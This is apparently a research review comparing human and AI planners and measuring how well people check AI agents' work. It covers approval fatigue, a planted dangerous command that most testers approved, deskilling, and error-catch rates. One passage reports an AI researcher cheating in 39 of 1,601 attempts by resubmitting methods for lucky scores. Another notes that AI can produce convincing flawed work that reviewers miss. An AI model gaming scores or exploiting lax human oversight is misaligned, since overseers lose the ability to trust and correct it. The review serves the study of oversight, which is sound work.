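Correa and colleagues studied people planning for themselves, but if people plan for AI workers in the same way, they will divide the work to suit their own limits. The engineer might organise a migration by folder because she can keep one folder in mind at a time. A worker that can search the whole program at once might do better to convert all the time-zone calculations first, wherever they occur, and then all the calendar calculations. AI workers have limits too, but these may be different from hers.

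Subgoals that suit the engineer do help her check the work, because a folder is easier to review than changes scattered over 200 files. Her understanding of the plan is also part of what is supposed to make the arrangement safe. Some of the inefficiency therefore comes from keeping the work easy to check.

### The case that human strategy is good enough

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that people would give up little by keeping long-term planning for themselves. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with one that consists entirely of AI. They expect AI to outperform people at engineering by a wide margin, but doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage in strategy.

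Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Small causes can have large effects, and firms and governments must deal with many other unpredictable people. Beyond some horizon, even a very capable forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to focus on questions that are neither trivially easy nor hopelessly uncertain.

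Some invented numbers illustrate this argument in the ceiling model. Suppose an AI planner raises r from 0.95 to 0.99 for choices whose results appear within days, from 0.5 to 0.8 when results take months, and from 0.10 to 0.15 when they take decades. With ten plans to choose from, the AI planner gains 0.06 standard deviations when results take days, 0.46 when they take months, and 0.08 when they take decades. The gain is largest for months because good judgement is easy over days and nearly impossible over decades.

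Barak and Edelman also distinguish between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive. An adviser can explain a decision through a measure that people understand, such as market share when it recommends selling a product at a loss. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that, like a deep chess combination, makes sense only after examining a vast number of possible moves and replies. The firm would have to trust the strategy for years, without understanding it, before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much, and that boards would be unlikely to accept them.

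In a reply to a reader, Barak described how a software company might work without an AI strategist. The company wants to maximise its profits a decade from now, but its leaders turn this goal into measures such as the speed of the website or the number of users. Anyone who proposes a new feature has to name the measure it will improve. Separate AI systems can then write the code, test it and evaluate the result. This is close to the arrangement in which people set the subgoals, and the leaders' choice of measures limits what the company can achieve. If they reward having more users when they should reward having more loyal ones, the AI workers will reliably improve the wrong measure.

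Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task and each step carries some risk of a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, fewer than 1% of attempts at a 100-step task would succeed. A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do. Developers have since trained models on tasks that take many hours, so this obstacle is smaller than it looked when the essay appeared in 2022. Training on strategies that take years to succeed or fail is still much harder, although a model can learn a lot about them from what people have written.

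### Test scores and weather forecasts

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which they take from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
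| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 |

Doctors score higher than chief executives, even though the heads of the largest firms earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of large firms score only 0.85 standard deviations above it.

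The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Chief executives of larger firms have higher scores, as we would expect if ability helped. But chief executives also need other qualities, such as charm, experience and luck, and people who are exceptional in several ways are rare. Suppose firms choose the top one in 1,000 people by an overall measure that has a correlation of only 0.25 with the test score. Those chosen would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the overall measure, but only 0.84 above it on the test, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large firms. The scores are therefore compatible with ability having a modest effect on who gets the job. They don't show how well anyone did the job, or what would happen with a planner far outside the human range.

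The division of jobs into short-term and long-term is also Barak and Edelman's own. One reader objected that scientists often follow decades-long plans, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Some politicians, by contrast, look no further than the next election. Edelman later agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if cleverer chief executives did better, advice from short-term AI might give ordinary ones the same benefit.

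The weather analogy is better, but it also has limits. Weather forecasts become much less accurate at longer ranges, and complex computer models have their greatest advantage over simple methods at a range of days to weeks. But the chart Barak and Edelman use, from a Quora answer, also shows that forecasts have improved significantly with better technology. A more capable forecaster can predict further ahead, and in a contest, predicting one day further than an opponent may be enough to win.

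A planner also differs from a forecaster in being able to act. A firm that can't predict which product customers will want in ten years can still save money, hire good engineers and keep several options open, all of which help in many possible futures. One critic of the essay pointed out that technology and economic output have kept growing for a long time, whereas the weather varies around a stable average. Barak replied that simple rules capture such trends well and that the rest is mostly noise. That is a fair answer about prediction, but a firm can also gain by growing faster than the trend.

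### Whether small advantages add up

A more serious objection is that a human chief executive can read only a small fraction of a company's information. One reader of the essay estimated that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, all of them summaries that other people had prepared. An AI chief executive could study the detailed records of every customer, perhaps 30 million times as much information. It might notice patterns that nobody would include in a summary, or ways for two distant parts of the company to help each other.

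The reader then posed a dilemma. If the human chief executive decides from summaries written by AI, the firm misses whatever a better-informed planner would have noticed. If the AI systems' analysis effectively settles each decision, the human is unnecessary, and the firm has built a long-term AI planner out of short-term ones.

The loss in the first case may be small for patterns with quick, measurable results. A person can have AI workers search customer records for better prices and then test those prices. It is harder to assign a search for connections that nobody has thought of. The second case is more troubling for anyone who wants humans to do the planning for safety's sake, because the person still appears to be in charge.

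Barak has since clarified that he thinks an AI chief executive wouldn't dominate people as chess programs do, but he doesn't think it would be worse than a human one. In 2023 he added that he wasn't claiming that AI without agency could bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop. His argument therefore allows for a real loss from human planning, even if it rules out an overwhelming one.

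The disagreement depends largely on whether advantages gained over months accumulate over years. Suppose an all-AI firm can't predict the next decade any better than a human chief executive, but makes slightly better decisions and so grows 1% more each quarter than its human-led rival. If it keeps every gain, it will be 49% larger after ten years. If the rival can copy each improvement within a year, the lead will never exceed about 4%. So the all-AI firm could pull far ahead even if Barak and Edelman are right that extra intelligence adds little to any single long-range prediction.

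A human-led firm can get many of the same gains by giving AI workers subgoals with quick results. It is most likely to fall behind on decisions with horizons too long for a subgoal but short enough for good judgement to matter, such as which product to build next year or how to organise a program that will grow for two years. Contests between human and AI planners can measure the difference, but only where the results arrive soon enough to score.

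## How human and AI planners compare in tests

A fair test would give a human planner and an AI planner the same task, workers and information, then score the results. Most tests differ from this in at least one way. Some let the person see an AI's suggestions, some allow the AI many more attempts, and some score plans by asking other people which they prefer.

### Advanced chess

Chess players were comparing human and machine planning long before language models existed. In *advanced* or *freestyle* chess, players may use any computer help. The chess program, or *engine*, does the calculating, while the person chooses the opening, decides which lines to search more deeply and picks the move. Players call this combination a *centaur*. Engines can also enter alone, so comparing their results with those of centaurs shows how much the person adds.

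The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs generally did better than engines, but *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that in the sixth tournament a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 participants and qualified for the final.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later graded the moves from these tournaments with a stronger engine, Stockfish 4. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, 85 were by freestyle players. Freestyle players did slightly worse than the engines on average error size, which Regan attributes to one series of engine matches with unusually good results.

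More direct evidence comes from a 2014 tournament for 30 invited players, who could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. They scored 55.7% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 points on the Elo chess rating scale. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. Centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the games. If each side had played White equally often, centaurs would have scored about 54%.

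Centaurs, which are teams of a human and an engine, scored evenly against a private engine that ran on very powerful hardware, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. They scored 58% against the other engines.

People seem to have helped most at the start of the game. Centaurs scored 65% with White but only 44% with Black, and Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening. Centaurs could prepare for a particular engine because its play was predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how a leading player chose a variation against an engine because he thought it gave him a better chance of winning.

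People also wasted time, entered moves wrongly and interrupted useful calculations. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several engines rated the position as a draw, and he exchanged pieces into an equal endgame. While Günes was thinking for three and a half minutes, his opponent noticed the winning move because another engine was examining it.

The 2014 games show a small human advantage at a time when, in Nickel's view, better technology was making the contest more even. Many people believe that human partners have since become a handicap. This is plausible because engines have improved a great deal, but the 2014 games are not evidence for it.

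### Editing an AI's plan

In 2014, the human in a centaur team was usually a skilled player with years of practice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested ordinary users on everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking flights. An AI based on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The 248 participants were split into four groups: one left everything to the AI, one could edit the plans, one could correct each action as the AI carried it out, and one could do both.

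The experimenters had chosen three tasks with flawed AI plans and three with correct ones. They rated every plan from 1 to 5:

| Task | AI's plan | After editing | Correct result: AI alone | Correct result: editing only | Correct result: editing and correcting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 75% |
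| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. The AI had put two transactions into one step, but the software carried out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Some participants noticed and split the step. The AI's plan for the alarms was already correct, and editing it significantly reduced the share of correct results.

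Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On average, their changes left the flawed plans' ratings about the same and lowered the correct plans' ratings by nearly 0.4 points. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a plan rated 5 can only get worse. But it means that as AI plans improve, a person who keeps editing them has fewer chances to help and more to do harm.

For the trip, the AI's plan was correct, but the AI often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. When people could correct the AI's actions but not its plan, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

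GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak model by current standards. The participants also worked from someone else's request, so they had no knowledge of their own to add, unlike the NASA engineers who adjusted Claude's Mars route using pictures it hadn't seen. The AI always wrote the first draft, so the experiment measured how well people revise a plan, which may differ from how well they make one.

The results are consistent with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

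### Directing the same AI worker

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison by changing the planner and keeping the worker the same. The planner, a person or an AI model, designed experiments on a set problem in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The worker, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results. The planner then decided what to try next. The worker was not told whether its planner was a person or a model.

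The human planners were 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours of calendar time, whichever came first.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each planner needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of experiments and a model needs 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match an expert's result from 40. It cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its confidence interval included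 1, which would mean no advantage over the experts.

The comparison somewhat favored people because it set each model's average over several runs against the best expert on each task. The multiplier also includes only the time when the chip is busy, so an expert's eight hours of sleep don't affect it unless the 120 hours run out. In a real project, the human planner's turnaround time would add to the AI's advantage.

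The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and results that were easy to check. They also gave every planner a problem, so the test doesn't show who would choose better problems.

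### Many attempts against one

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave an AI much more freedom. They asked it for training methods that reduce faults such as deception, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in small language models. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each copy proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The copies could read one another's results.

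Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The experimenters implemented the ideas and scored them on the same tests. The AI's best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the AI's top method was the best of roughly 150. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the formula for choosing among plans gives a best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, only 1.0 above it. So the AI could have won easily without having better ideas on average. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and take the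 result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match.

This makes the result weaker evidence about individual judgement, but the number of attempts is still an advantage. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human one $150. A firm that can test 150 ideas overnight has less need for someone who can pick the best four.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether human direction helps by starting 30 runs with a human idea and letting the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. The AI had to try the human idea first but could drop it if another approach was clearly better, so a poor idea did little harm. A planner who insisted on a poor idea might have done more harm. People had also already chosen the faults and the tests that defined success, which may have been the most important planning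 decisions.

The AI did less well against Anthropic's own training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an automated audit of ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The comparison favours the AI because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit.

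An AI can also exploit quick feedback. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

An earlier project at Anthropic had a similar imbalance in effort. It aimed to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision without losing the strong model's advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in about a week, two researchers recovered about 23% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose. AI agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times the researchers' hours. The result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, so much of the agents' lead may not carry over to practical use.

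### Choosing what to work on

People seem to keep more of an advantage in deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs, chosen because the researchers were confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

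The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

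The models' weakness may come partly from how they read the proposals. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each proposal answered it. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

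Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than success. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which is 77% when a is about 87%. A perfect judge would then agree with the experts 87% of the time, and a model that agrees 60% of the time would be right on about 64% of the pairs. So if the experts' mistakes are independent, the model really is the worse judge. But if experts share the same mistakes, perhaps because they all overrate a fashionable method, a judge who avoids those mistakes will lose points for it.

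Anthropic also tested smaller research decisions. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the person had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's step. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

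These figures show that the models are improving, but not that they are better than people. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a model with the same ability as the person would probably win more than half the time. To measure how often the model would have made things worse, the test would also have to include moments when the person chose well. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in judgement, including deciding which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end.

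### How much depends on feedback

AI planners did best in TasteVal and in the search for training methods, where they could try something, see a score within hours and try again. They did worst in TASTE, where they had to judge a proposal without seeing it tried. Quick feedback lets an AI planner correct a bad choice before it does much harm, and it lets developers train models on many similar decisions.

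Chess is an exception. A game gives a clear result within a few hours, and engines had been far stronger than any unaided person for years, but centaurs (people playing with engines) still had a small lead over engines alone in 2014. They could use the engines' calculations and add preparation that an engine playing alone did not do. So even if an AI planner beats people in a quick test, a person with AI advisers might still add something. The experts in TasteVal had no AI advisers.

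Everyday tasks don't fit the pattern neatly either. Participants made the AI's plan for setting an alarm worse, even though the task is simple and easy to check. Others improved its flawed plan for a currency exchange. The quality of the AI's original plan mattered more than how clearly success could be defined.

The evidence for slow work is also flawed, because when a result takes years, a test has to rely on human opinion, which builds in some advantage for people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is hard to judge in this way, an AI can produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Putting a person in charge of planning wouldn't solve this unless the person could recognise the errors.

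The tests are also short. A chess game lasts a few hours, an attempt at TasteVal lasts at most five days, and most of the searches for training methods lasted no more than two days. None of them covers decisions that take months to succeed or fail, so they don't show whether human or AI planners would make such decisions better. They also can't settle Barak and Edelman's argument about strategy over many years.

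Some evidence shows how much planning people have already handed over for longer work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for the public to follow this. The company estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

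IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

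The estimate suggests that for about a quarter of this work, people mainly state the goal and supervise, while Claude chooses many of the subgoals. It doesn't show that Claude plans better than the staff would, because a company may delegate planning when its staff are busy or when a slightly worse plan today is more useful than a better one next week.

METR has examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but readers can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also reports that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

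## Human error in approving plans and checking work

A human planner also has to notice when a worker has made a mistake, because later subgoals build on earlier results. In the 20-subgoal migration, suppose that 10% of the results contain an error and the engineer catches 80% of those errors. Then 2% of the subgoals leave an error behind, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

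More generally, if a fraction e of n steps contain an error and the person catches a fraction d of them, the chance is 1 − (1 − e(1 − d))^n. With e at 10% and n at 20:

| Share of errors caught | Chance that at least one gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2 |
| 50% | 64% | 1 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.02 |

To keep the chance below 5%, the engineer would have to catch more than 97% of the errors.

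A more accurate AI worker can make the outcome worse if the human checking its work trusts it too much. Suppose the worker's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the human then catches only 50% of errors instead of 80%. Across 20 independent tasks, the chance that at least one error gets through rises from 33% to 40%.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, that corrections never introduce new ones, and that missed errors are never found later. In practice, one misunderstood instruction may cause several errors at once, and work on a later subgoal may reveal an earlier mistake. Many errors also do little harm. The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which several recent studies have measured.

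### How many errors people find

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

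The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
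|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A human planner may be especially prone to this mistake because she wrote the plan and already finds it reasonable.

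For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record of the agent's work and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display and scored slightly higher with the new one because they rejected fewer right answers. The errors they caught took an average of 230 seconds to find with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one.

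The new display also made people's confidence less informative. On a 1-to-7 scale, the confidence of people using the ordinary display averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82.

At a catch rate of 13 in 24, the chance of missing at least one error in the migration is about 61%. The engineer knows her project better than these participants knew their tasks, which should help her. But the participants knew their job was to look for errors, and several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life.

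### How people treat requests for approval

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Still, if the engineer caught 13.6% of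 errors, her checks would lower the chance of an undetected error in the migration only from 88% to 84%.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them may just want something different, so the rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans they catch. But it suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, which is a reason for a planner to avoid approving commands one by one.

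Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows users shifting from approving actions to supervising them as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This supervision works only if the user is watching at the right moment. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

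Some approval requests are nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

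Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. All the survey data are self-reported.

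Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

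Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but the agents may also have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. Their analysis linked the rise in approvals more to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which is evidence against improved agents as the explanation. However, experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, and doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent more.

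### Losing the practice that checking needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. The supervisor has to follow a lot of fast-moving information while trying to do her own work. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skills and project knowledge she needs to notice mistakes.

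The argument extends one that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". When a machine does most of a job, its operator gets little practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to take over in unusual cases, which often demand the most skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) adds that better AI makes the problem worse, because people rely on it more and the skills it replaces become harder to maintain.

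A human planner is in a better position than someone who only approves an AI's plans, because she still practises planning. But she no longer writes the code, so she may become worse at judging it. She may also lose her feel for which tasks are easy or difficult, which she needs to write good subgoals.

Mitchell and colleagues, who did no experiments of their own, draw on studies in which people accepted wrong suggestions from automated systems, developers' accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and research into how people think when they use AI. This evidence supports the claim that people often supervise badly. There is much less evidence that follows the same people over time, which is needed to show that supervision itself makes them worse.

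Supervisors' approvals could also create a feedback loop. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, and developers train AI systems on those approvals, the systems may learn to sound confident and discourage close reading. Nobody has shown that this happens at scale, but it would be a particular problem for short-horizon workers if their training relies on such approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having supervisors write down their own view before they see the AI's, showing related actions together, scheduling breaks and rotations, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest removing productivity targets that reward quick approval. They take many of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation and don't test them on AI agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

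The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths. Doctors found an adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 22.4% after (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the study: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

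A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors.

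The Polish result amounts to a fall of about 27% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a larger growth. The two studies measured different things, but their results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A small study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later.

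In programming, the main evidence is about learning new skills rather than losing old ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers completed exercises using an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards and were not significantly faster. The four who delegated most averaged below 40% on the quiz, while five who asked the AI for explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are tiny, but *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found a similar pattern. People's later skill was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

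This is a reason for the engineer to convert a few files herself before she assigns the rest. She would learn how the new library behaves, and therefore what a faulty conversion looks like.

### Catching more errors without more human time

Automatic tests can catch some of the errors for the engineer. If they catch half and she catches 80% of the rest, 10% get past both. The chance of missing at least one error in the migration then falls from 33% to 18%.

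This assumes that she finds the errors the tests miss as often as she finds the others. In the experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to recognise than a subtle bug or a poor plan. A check that blocked everything would catch every danger, so a useful check must also let harmless work through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to running systems themselves. METR's study of project maintainers showed that ordinary tests also miss many faults.

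Breast cancer screening provides the strongest evidence that automation can save human time and still find more problems. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI helped radiologists decide which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

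The engineer can concentrate her attention in a similar way. Suppose that five of the 20 subgoals are risky, with a 30% chance of an error, and the other 15 have a chance of about 3.3%, so the average is still 10%. If she checks everything quickly and catches half of the errors, an average of one error gets through. If she spends the same time on only the five risky subgoals and catches 95% of their errors, the average falls to 0.58. But if errors are equally likely everywhere, checking only five subgoals lets through an average of 1.5. She therefore needs to know which subgoals are risky, or have a tool that identifies them.

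Irreversible actions are a good place to start human review because they are rare. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, though this estimate is rough because Claude made it from limited information. A person who reviewed only irreversible actions would have far fewer requests to read, but would rely on software to identify those actions.

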